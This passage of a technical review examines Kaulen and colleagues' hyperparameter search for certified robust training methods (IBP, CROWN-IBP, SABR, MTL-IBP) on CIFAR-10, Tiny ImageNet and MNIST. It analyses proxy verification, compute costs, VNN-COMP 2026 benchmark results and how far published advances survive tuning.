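A front can contain many networks with almost identical accuracies, and verifying each of them would waste days of computing. When a front has more than five members, Kaulen and colleagues group them by single-linkage clustering. Each network starts as its own cluster, and clusters merge until no network is less than 0.05 from a network in another cluster, measured as the straight-line distance on a plot of natural accuracy against the proxy. α,β-CROWN then verifies one randomly chosen network from each cluster.

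The paper gives no unit for the 0.05 threshold, but it is almost certainly 0.05 of a percentage point, or five test images out of 10,000. The paper states accuracies as percentages but computes hypervolumes on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.05 would mean five percentage points. α,β-CROWN verified 13 networks on the IBP front for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If these had to be at least five points apart, the front would be at least 60 points long. But natural accuracy on this front lies between the 40% minimum and 62.2%, and the proxy lies between the 25% minimum and 35.4%. Since one accuracy falls whenever the other rises, the front can be at most 33 points long.

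On that scale, suppose three networks have these accuracies:

- P: 80.00% natural and 50.00% on the proxy;
- Q: 79.97% and 50.03%;
- R: 79.94% and 50.06%.

P and Q are 0.042 apart, and so are Q and R, so all three end up in one cluster even though P and R are 0.085 apart. Such chains could in principle merge quite different networks, but the threshold is so small that a chain would have to be very long to do so.

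The threshold is a tenth of the half-point difference that Kaulen and colleagues treat as significant when they compare results. It is strict enough that few useful networks should be lost, but a looser threshold would save more computation. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, they verified two IBP networks that turned out to differ by only about 0.2 points in both natural and certified accuracy. Clustering by the proxy also carries a small risk, because two networks with the same CROWN results may differ under complete verification, and the random choice may then discard the better one.

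### How cheap verifiers can reverse a ranking

Mao and colleagues certified their six CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation radius of 2/255 with MN-BaB and with two verifiers that need less compute. The columns show the share of images that each verifier certified.

| Training method | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
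| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The networks rank in the opposite order under IBP and MN-BaB. Complete verification adds less than two points of certified accuracy for the IBP-trained network but almost 64 for the MTL-IBP network, whose training put very little weight on tight intervals.

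Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this kind of agreement. Rank the n networks under each verifier, and let d be the difference between a network's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n · (n² − 1)),

which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these six networks, ρ is −1 between IBP and MN-BaB and −0.94 between CROWN-IBP and MN-BaB.

Full CROWN is tighter than CROWN-IBP, but it also ranks the methods incorrectly. Among the published configurations that Kaulen and colleagues retrained for this test, CROWN certified more images for IBP than for MTL-IBP or SABR. Under complete verification, the original MTL-IBP and SABR networks had certified accuracy well above any published IBP result.

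The main comparison avoids this problem because the search compares configurations only within the same method, and the comparison between methods uses the α,β-CROWN results. But two side experiments compare fronts using only incomplete verification. One compares MTL-IBP with CC-IBP and Exp-IBP, and the other compares the full search with a search that varies only α. Small differences in those experiments could change or reverse under a complete verifier.

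### How well the proxy ranks one method's networks

Within a single method, the proxy only has to rank the networks roughly correctly. Kaulen and colleagues tested whether it does by correlating the proxy with the α,β-CROWN results. The number of networks used for each correlation is in brackets.

| Test | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.74 (11) | 0.85 (10) | 0.67 (11) | 0.33 (10) |
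| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.00 (13) | 1.00 (8) | 0.84 (12) | 0.98 (12) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.62 (9) | 0.70 (5) | 0.39 (7) | 1.00 (2) |

They describe the average correlation of 0.76 as high. The average falls to 0.74 without the MTL-IBP result on Tiny ImageNet, which was computed from only two networks and so could only have been 1 or −1. The average is also much higher at 8/255 (0.95), where the proxy is nearly perfect, than at 2/255 (0.65), where complete verification adds the most.

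All these networks came from a front based on the proxy, where natural accuracy falls as the proxy rises. If complete verification had kept them in the same order, ρ would be 1 and they would all still be on the front. When two networks swap places, ρ drops below 1, and the one with the higher natural accuracy now also has the higher certified accuracy, so it dominates the other. The value of 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 therefore means that some networks on the proxy front were no longer on the front once α,β-CROWN was used to measure certified accuracy.

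Using the proxy probably does less harm in practice than the correlation of 0.33 suggests. The final MTL-IBP front at 2/255 spans only 62.8% to 64.6% certified accuracy, so small differences can change the order. Correlations are also usually lower among similar candidates. The proxy would probably agree better with complete verification across all 300 trials, including the many poor ones.

But the more serious error would be to reject a good network, and these correlations can't reveal it because no rejected network went through complete verification. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge the gap but say that a proper analysis would be computationally infeasible. They argue that the proxy must capture the important differences, since the search found networks better than the previous state of the art. That result shows the proxy is good enough to find improvements, but not how many better networks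 it missed.

Verifying a random sample of the rejected networks would be feasible. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, verification took about 21 hours per MTL-IBP network at 2/255. At that rate, verifying 30 rejected networks would take about 620 hours, less than half the time the study took to verify the ten networks from this front.

### Whether the 40% minimum excludes good networks

At 2/255, the search counts a network as feasible only if the proxy reaches 40%. CROWN-IBP certified only 23.31% of images for CTBench's MTL-IBP network, which had the highest certified accuracy in that benchmark, and 30.92% for its STAPS network. Both networks might still have met the 40% threshold, because the proxy also includes full CROWN.

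The retrained MTL-IBP configuration suggests that CTBench's network would have passed. It used α = 0.004, compared with 0.01 in CTBench. A smaller α generally leaves the bounds looser, yet CROWN still certified 50.09% of the retrained network's images. The two configurations also differ in other settings, so this is only a rough guide. The networks on the final MTL-IBP front all met the minimum with even smaller values of α, between 0.001 and 0.002 in the three configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list.

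The limit is more likely to matter at the end of the front with the highest natural accuracy. If the gap between proxy accuracy and the accuracy found by complete verification were as large as in the published SABR configuration, a network that just missed the limit could still have a certified accuracy of about 56%. The limit is therefore stricter in effect for methods with loose bounds than for IBP, whose proxy and final accuracy are nearly equal.

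### What the search and the verification cost

The table gives the computing time for each method in the main comparison. Each experiment used one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| Test | Method | Search, hours | Networks verified | Verification, hours | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 96 | 11 | 226 | 7.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 318 | 10 | 752 | 27.1 |
| | SABR | 227 | 11 | 1,590 | 52.0 |
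| | MTL-IBP | 237 | 10 | 1,315 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 159 | 13 | 494 | 13.7 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 457 | 8 | 202 | 9.1 |
| | SABR | 297 | 12 | 518 | 15.5 |
| | MTL-IBP | 340 | 12 | 391 | 11.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 758 | 9 | 408 | 16.3 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 1,568 | 5 | 210 | 15.1 |
| | SABR | 1,495 | 7 | 888 | 45.7 |
| | MTL-IBP | 1,577 | 2 | 208 | 37.4 |

The search took about 7,500 hours and complete verification about 7,200, although only 110 of the 3,600 trained networks were verified this way. At 2/255, verification took more than four times as long as the search. On Tiny ImageNet, where training is slow, the search took three times as long as verification. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the long verification time at 2/255 to the large number of images that only a complete verifier can certify there. On different hardware, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for this test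 also took longer to certify (about 75 hours) than to train (about 10 hours).

Most of this verification time goes to a few difficult images. Kaulen and colleagues recomputed the fronts with shorter timeouts and found that 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 250 seconds on Tiny ImageNet were enough to recover most of the networks on the final fronts.

| Test | Method | Hours at 1,000 seconds | Shorter timeout | Hours at shorter timeout | Reduction |
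|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 1,311 | 100 seconds | 208 | 6.3-fold |
| | SABR | 1,585 | 100 seconds | 227 | 7.0-fold |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 208 | 250 seconds | 119 | 1.7-fold |
| | SABR | 888 | 250 seconds | 445 | 2.0-fold |

The paper says that lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cuts verification time on CIFAR-10 more than tenfold, but its figures show a six- to sevenfold reduction. A reduction of more than tenfold is impossible, because an image that runs for the full 1,000 seconds still uses 100 under the shorter limit, and every other image saves proportionally less. For MTL-IBP, 84% of the verification time under the longer limit was spent on images that had already run for 100 seconds.

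Longer timeouts raise the certified accuracies but usually don't change the shape of the fronts much, so a short timeout is enough to decide which networks belong on a front. Accuracies for publication still need to be measured with a long timeout, or at least the same timeout as the results they are compared with. Kaulen and colleagues advise anyone short of computing power to reduce the timeout before the number of trials, because running fewer trials degrades the fronts more.

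### The case for training towards cheap verification

Because verification takes so much compute, Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to develop training methods whose networks are easier to verify, instead of using ever longer timeouts to certify a few more images. One reason is that if a fair comparison requires thousands of hours on expensive processors, it may exclude most research groups. Another is that long timeouts add little to a comparison if short ones already distinguish the methods.

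The accuracy lost by limiting verification compute would depend on how strict the limit is. The timeout experiments suggest that limiting branch and bound to 100 seconds would cause a small loss. Using IBP alone would cause a severe loss at 2/255. In CTBench, the network that IBP could certify best was about 11 points behind MTL-IBP on natural accuracy and eight points behind on certified accuracy, even with MN-BaB as the verifier. The case for using less compute is stronger at 8/255, where incomplete verifiers already certify most of the images that can be certified.

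### The hard cases in VNN-COMP 2026

Better verifiers would also reduce the computation needed to measure certified accuracy. To encourage work on them, Kaulen proposed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training for the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe its six networks, all trained with MTL-IBP. The wide versions of CNN7 have more filters per layer. The last column gives the share of test images on which α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds.

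| Test | Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

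The first network dominates all four fronts that the multi-objective search found at 2/255. It exceeds both the highest natural accuracy on any front, 83.10% from SABR, and the highest certified accuracy, 64.61% from MTL-IBP. The search had therefore not reached the limit of what MTL-IBP can do with a CNN7. The competition report does not explain how the network's training differed, so the search may have missed it because of the proxy, or for another reason such as the batch size, the search ranges or the number of trials.

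There are also enough timeouts at 2/255 to affect a comparison. If every undecided image were robust, certified accuracy would be 72.62% for the CNN7 and 74.61% for the wide version. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out. Kaulen sorted the checks by how long α,β-CROWN had taken and drew ten per network: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. The competition allowed six hours for the 60 instances, an average of six minutes each.

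| Verifier | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Solved, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |

α,β-CROWN came first even though Kaulen had chosen the instances by what was difficult for α,β-CROWN itself, which if anything favoured its rivals. It still left 22 unsolved. Vibecheck, in second place, is a new verifier that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

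SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN and an optimised version of CROWN, without branch and bound. Its PGD attack found as many counterexamples as the two leading tools, but the tool proved no instance robust, so the remaining proofs on these networks depend on branch and bound. The instances overrepresent hard images, so this result is weak evidence of how CROWN does on a whole test set.

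## What the tuned fronts show about IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP

With every method tuned by the same search, SABR and MTL-IBP perform much better than IBP and CROWN-IBP at small perturbation radii, whether a user cares more about natural or certified accuracy. At larger radii, the four methods perform similarly, and IBP, the oldest, is the best choice for some users.

Kaulen and colleagues list the settings of up to three networks per front, the two at its ends and one from the middle. The table gives each network's natural accuracy followed by its certified accuracy, in per cent.

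| Test | Method | Highest natural | Middle | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
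| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 31.21 / 20.96 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | (only two networks) | 39.75 / 30.67 |

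### Small radii

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the SABR network with 79.90% natural and 64.49% certified accuracy exceeds the highest natural accuracy and the highest certified accuracy on both the IBP and CROWN-IBP fronts, so it dominates every network on them. MTL-IBP's middle network does too. The combined front therefore contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks.

Kaulen and colleagues call these two methods complementary, with SABR better at high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP better at high certified accuracy. On this test, the evidence that MTL-IBP is better at high certified accuracy is weak. Its best certified accuracy is 0.12 points above SABR's, or 12 images out of 10,000, and Kaulen and colleagues count only differences above half a point. SABR's middle network also dominates every MTL-IBP network on the front whose natural accuracy is 79.95% or more. A user would prefer MTL-IBP's middle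 network to SABR's only if they valued a point of certified accuracy almost five times as highly as a point of natural accuracy.

The MTL-IBP network from the verification competition dominates every entry in the table for this test, so it would be rash to conclude that SABR is the better method at this radius.

On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP and SABR do complement each other. They are again the only methods on the combined front, and each of the two MTL-IBP networks alone dominates the IBP and CROWN-IBP fronts. MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 1.8 points higher than SABR's, but its best natural accuracy is 2.5 points lower. Among the listed networks, an MTL-IBP network has the highest weighted score, as defined earlier, when the weight on natural accuracy is below 0.58, and a SABR network does when the weight is above 0.58.

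On this test, SABR's extreme network has 0.17 points more natural accuracy than its middle one but 4.29 points less certified accuracy. Few people would choose it, although it belongs on the front by definition.

### Large radii

All four methods contribute to the combined front on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with IBP and CROWN-IBP at the end with high natural accuracy and SABR and MTL-IBP at the end with high certified accuracy. Among the listed networks, the IBP network with 62.20% natural and 28.33% certified accuracy has the best weighted score when the weight on natural accuracy is above 0.56.

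The tuned front shows that IBP can reach almost 14 points more natural accuracy than the 48.51% Mao and colleagues list in CTBench, with seven points less certified accuracy than the 35.28% they list. A table with one row per method hides this option, and makes IBP look suitable only when certified accuracy matters far more than natural accuracy.

IBP's place on the Pareto front is weak in the middle, where a SABR network dominates IBP's middle network. De Palma and colleagues trained that SABR network with τ = 0.4 for their validation study, and it reached 57.23% natural and 33.47% certified accuracy. The SABR and MTL-IBP fronts stop at about 59% natural accuracy, so IBP and CROWN-IBP have no competition above that level.

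It is less clear why the SABR and MTL-IBP fronts stop where they do. A smaller τ or α should raise natural accuracy further, and MTL-IBP's front ends at 32.55% certified accuracy, well above the 25% minimum. Networks beyond this point may have fallen below the minimum on the proxy, although a complete verifier might have certified more. Another possible reason is that the search let IBP weight the natural loss through κ but gave SABR and MTL-IBP no such setting. The result shows that IBP is competitive at high natural accuracy under this protocol, but it doesn't rule out that SABR and MTL-IBP could reach the same natural accuracy.

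At the other end, the highest certified accuracies of the four methods range only from 34.78% to 35.74%. This confirms, for certified accuracy, the earlier finding by Mao and colleagues that the methods converge at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues add that the methods also differ much less in natural accuracy than earlier papers suggested.

This ceiling applies to IBP-based training of ordinary ReLU networks, not to certified robustness in general. In De Palma and colleagues' comparison, SortNet, an architecture that Zhang and colleagues designed to be robust to ℓ∞ perturbations, reached 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. The tuned SABR network with nearly the same natural accuracy has 5.4 points lower certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues point out that SortNet does worse than SABR at small radii and that its design protects against only one type of perturbation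 at a time. Its result still shows that certified accuracy at 8/255 can be several points higher than any of the four methods reached with tuning.

On MNIST at 0.3, the methods perform almost equally well. Kaulen and colleagues ran the same search but limited α,β-CROWN to 300 seconds per image. IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the combined front, and the networks listed from it have natural accuracies between 98.52% and 98.77% and certified accuracies between 93.43% and 94.00%. IBP has the highest certified accuracy, five images better than the 93.95% of TAPS, the best result in CTBench, even though the verifier there had more than three times as long per image. A difference of five images means little, but eight years of new methods seem to have achieved little on this test. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that IBP-based training has probably reached its limit there, and they advise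 caution about small reported advances on MNIST.

### Published results against tuned ones

For each published result, Kaulen and colleagues picked a network from the same method's front that came close to it or beat it. The two middle columns below give the published pairs, and the last two give the pairs for the chosen networks, again with natural accuracy first.

| Test | Method | Earlier paper | CTBench | Tuned, against earlier paper | Tuned, against CTBench |
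|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
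| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
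| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.67 / 93.10 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.55 / 93.89 | 98.52 / 94.00 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.18 / 92.98 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 97.98 / 93.22 | 97.94 / 93.25 |
| | SABR | 98.75 / 93.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.77 / 93.43 | 98.75 / 93.55 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.80 / 93.62 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.66 / 93.73 | 98.66 / 93.73 |

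(For SABR on MNIST, Kaulen and colleagues give the earlier certified accuracy as 92.98%. The table has the 93.40% that Müller and colleagues reported, which shrinks the apparent gain from 45 images to three.)

Outside MNIST, the tuned network dominates the published one in 19 of 24 cases, so those 19 published configurations were undertuned. They include all eight on Tiny ImageNet and seven of the eight at 2/255.

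The most striking case is CROWN-IBP at 2/255, which originally had 71.52% natural and 53.97% certified accuracy and reaches 76.78% and 59.86% after tuning. Part of the gain in certified accuracy comes from a stronger verifier, since the original paper used fast interval bounds. CTBench is a cleaner comparison because it used a complete verifier. It lists CROWN-IBP at 67.60% natural and 57.11% certified accuracy, and the middle network on CROWN-IBP's tuned front has the same certified accuracy with ten points more natural accuracy.

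De Palma and colleagues had already found by hand a SABR network with 38.68% natural and 25.85% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. The automated search raised these to 40.61% and 28.86%, a clear improvement of about two and three points. The table shows a much larger gain because it leaves out this network and starts from one with 28.85% and 20.46%.

The search did worst at 8/255, where no SABR network on the front reaches either published certified accuracy, 35.13% or 35.34%. This is probably because the search limited τ to at most 0.5. SABR with τ = 1 is IBP training, so there is no obvious reason for SABR to have a lower maximum certified accuracy than IBP after a full search.

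One MTL-IBP network on the 8/255 front has a certified accuracy of 35.74%, higher than both published results, but its natural accuracy is lower than either. CTBench's MTL-IBP network dominates the tuned network that Kaulen and colleagues compare it with, by 0.10 and 0.14 points. For both SABR and MTL-IBP, the search mostly found networks with higher natural accuracy and slightly lower certified accuracy than the published ones. For IBP and CROWN-IBP at the same radius, the tuned networks dominate all four published networks.

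On MNIST, the search fell meaningfully short of one older result. CTBench's CROWN-IBP network dominates both tuned CROWN-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues list, by at least half a point of natural accuracy and 0.65 points of certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP is missing from the combined MNIST front more because of the search than because of the method.

### Whether the code explains the gains

Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in CTRAIN and got networks close to the published ones, which suggests that the new code base alone did not produce these gains. The networks' adversarial accuracies allow a stronger test.

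Adversarial accuracy is an upper limit on certified accuracy. At 2/255, the retrained CROWN-IBP configuration had an adversarial accuracy of 57.82%, while the tuned front reaches 60.94% certified accuracy. For SABR the limit was 64.06%, and the tuned middle network has 64.11% certified accuracy and 2.3 points more natural accuracy. So even with a perfect verifier, the published configurations, retrained in the same code, would have had lower certified accuracy than the tuned ones.

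The test is inconclusive for IBP's certified accuracy, because the retrained network's upper bound of 57.50% is higher than any certified accuracy on the tuned IBP front. But natural accuracy can be measured without a verifier, and it rose from 67.35% for the retrained IBP network to 71.40% for the tuned one. At 8/255, it rose by 4.6 points for IBP and 8.3 for CROWN-IBP. The code base and the network were the same, so the new training settings must account for most of these gains.

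Kaulen and colleagues ran the check only on CIFAR-10, although several of the largest gains are on Tiny ImageNet. This hardly matters for SABR, because De Palma and colleagues got most of the improvement with different code. Nobody has separated the effect of the settings from that of the software for IBP and CROWN-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, though the CIFAR-10 results make it unlikely that the software alone explains the gains.

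### How much of each claimed advance survives

The next table shows how far one method leads another in the original publications and after tuning. Earlier work mostly aimed for certified accuracy, so the tuned columns compare the networks with the highest certified accuracy on each front. All figures are in percentage points, with natural accuracy first.

| Claimed advance | Test | Lead as published | Lead after tuning |
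|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP over IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +4.68 / +1.12 | +7.15 / +4.95 |
| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −2.65 / −1.59 | −1.25 / −0.57 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | −0.30 / +0.06 | −1.10 / +0.38 |
| SABR over IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +12.40 / +9.99 | +10.72 / +8.50 |
| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | +3.44 / +0.16 | +3.95 / −0.39 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | +2.93 / +2.59 | +8.69 / +7.04 |
| SABR over CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +7.72 / +8.87 | +3.57 / +3.55 |
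| MTL-IBP over SABR | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +0.87 / +0.40 | −0.80 / +0.12 |
| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | +0.97 / +0.31 | −3.06 / +0.78 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | +8.71 / +5.63 | −0.86 / +1.81 |

CROWN-IBP improves on IBP at 2/255 by more than anyone had reported. Its middle network, with 77.69% natural and 57.11% certified accuracy, dominates the entire IBP front. But at 8/255, IBP is slightly better at both ends of the range. On Tiny ImageNet, CTBench had reported CROWN-IBP ahead of IBP by 1.7 and 2.3 points, but after tuning, IBP has higher natural accuracy and CROWN-IBP leads by only 0.38 points on certified accuracy.

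Müller and colleagues' claim that SABR beats every earlier method on both accuracies holds up well at small radii. After tuning, SABR's lead over IBP is slightly smaller than published at 2/255 and two to three times as large as published on Tiny ImageNet. Its lead over CROWN-IBP at 2/255 is less than half the published one but still about 3.5 points on each accuracy. At 8/255 the claim fails, because IBP has higher maximum natural and certified accuracies. SABR keeps an advantage only between those two extremes, where, for example, it reaches 54.93% natural and 34.96% certified accuracy, compared with 52.59% and 35.09% for IBP.

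MTL-IBP's published lead over SABR shrinks the most after tuning. On CIFAR-10, the lead was under one point in both natural and certified accuracy at both radii, and after tuning neither method dominates the other. On Tiny ImageNet, De Palma and colleagues claimed gains of at least 8.58 points in natural accuracy and 3.93 points in certified accuracy over the best earlier results. Against tuned SABR, the natural accuracy lead disappears and about a third of the certified accuracy lead remains. However, De Palma and colleagues' main thesis was that any expressive loss, a category in which they include SABR, does well when carefully tuned. The fronts fit that thesis better than they fit a ranking with MTL-IBP at the top.

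These results help resolve an apparent contradiction in Kaulen and colleagues' paper. They write in the abstract that past advances are less pronounced than assumed, but in the conclusion that the improvements at small radii are more pronounced than assumed, especially in natural accuracy.

The abstract is right about the steps from one method to the next, such as from SABR to MTL-IBP, and about nearly everything at 8/255. The paper's introduction includes this qualification about larger radii, but the abstract omits it. The conclusion is right that the best networks at small radii are better than any previously reported, and right about SABR's distance from IBP on Tiny ImageNet. If "improvements" means the lead of new methods over IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the conclusion overstates them, because SABR's lead there fell by about 1.5 points in both natural and certified accuracy. IBP had also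 been undertuned.

### Methods outside the main comparison

Kaulen and colleagues also searched for the fronts of CC-IBP and Exp-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP performed about equally well, with MTL-IBP better at high certified accuracy and CC-IBP better at high natural accuracy. Exp-IBP was slightly worse. At 8/255, the three fronts were close, but MTL-IBP's dominated the other two.

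This side experiment used only incomplete verification, which can misjudge networks with loose bounds. De Palma and colleagues' own results with a complete verifier give reason for caution. At 2/255 they certified 63.78% of images for CC-IBP and 63.24% for MTL-IBP, at almost identical natural accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, where Kaulen and colleagues did not run the two extra losses, both had dominated MTL-IBP in the original paper:

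- CC-IBP: 38.61% natural and 26.39% certified accuracy;
- Exp-IBP: 38.71% and 26.18%;
- MTL-IBP: 37.56% and 26.09%.

The differences in certified accuracy are small, and a full search could reverse them. MTL-IBP may not be the strongest method in its family on every test, so the combined front for Tiny ImageNet could still move.

TAPS and STAPS have no tuned fronts. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, some tuned network dominates each of their published networks, including those in CTBench. At 8/255, even an IBP network with 50.98% natural and 35.35% certified accuracy dominates both published TAPS networks. This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because SABR's published networks were also behind the present front before tuning. STAPS is built on SABR's small boxes, so it might gain as much from the same search. CTRAIN already supports both TAPS and STAPS, and the main obstacle is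 probably the compute needed for the search and verification.

### Five architectures

All the fronts so far come from the standard CNN7. In their study of propagation tightness, Mao and colleagues argued that networks for IBP-based training should be wide and only moderately deep. When they trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Widening a CNN7 up to sixteen-fold kept raising that share, with diminishing gains.

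Widening the networks brought modest gains on test images. Doubling the width of the SABR network at 2/255 raised natural accuracy from 79.24% to 79.89% and certified accuracy from 62.84% to 63.28%. The study states that more width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but in its own figures IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 34.17% to 33.98%. Tuning SABR without widening the network helped more than doubling the width, bringing natural accuracy to 81.96% and certified accuracy to 64.11% on the same test.

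Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with four more architectures to test whether the advice about width holds across whole fronts. These were a narrow CNN7 with half as many filters per convolutional layer, a wide CNN7 with twice as many, a CNN5 that is two layers shallower, and a CNN9 that is two layers deeper. They then computed one front for each training method from the networks of all five architectures.

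The wide CNN7 did very well across the range, but other architectures also reached the fronts. Standard CNN7 networks made up more than half of the pooled SABR front, mainly towards the end with high certified accuracy. Three more were on the MTL-IBP front and one was on the IBP front. The MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP fronts each also included one CNN5. Kaulen and colleagues name no CNN9 and no narrow CNN7 on the fronts, which fits the earlier finding that extra depth doesn't help.

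Kaulen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because they limited verification to 300 seconds per image. A short timeout favours small networks, which have fewer neurons for the verifier to split. Even with 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN ran out of time more than twice as often on the wide competition network for this test as on the standard one. The standard CNN7 may also have had a longer time limit, since the list of computing requirements marks only the four additional architectures, among the CIFAR-10 experiments, as verified with the shorter one. The wide network did well despite the short timeout, which strengthens the case for width. SABR's better results with the standard CNN7 at high certified accuracy are less certain, because a longer timeout would help the wide network most there.

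## Which hyperparameters account for the improvements

The tuned networks improve on the published ones mainly because of their training settings, but each configuration has at least twelve, and the search could change them all at once. Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much each setting matters using functional analysis of variance (fANOVA). They also list the settings of 35 networks from the fronts, which can be compared with the settings Mao and colleagues chose for CTBench.

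### How fANOVA measures importance

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, showed how to compute fANOVA quickly from the records that a hyperparameter search leaves behind. (Hoos is also an author of the Pareto-front study.) The method has three steps:

1. Fit a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict accuracy from the settings.
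2. For each value of one setting, average the forest's predictions over all possible values of the other settings.
3. Calculate how much this average varies across the setting's range, and divide by the variance of all the predictions.

The result is the share of the variance that the setting explains by itself. The following invented example has two settings, and its entries are certified accuracies.

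| | Short ramp-up | Long ramp-up |
|---|---|---|
| Low κ | 50% | 52% |
| High κ | 54% | 60% |

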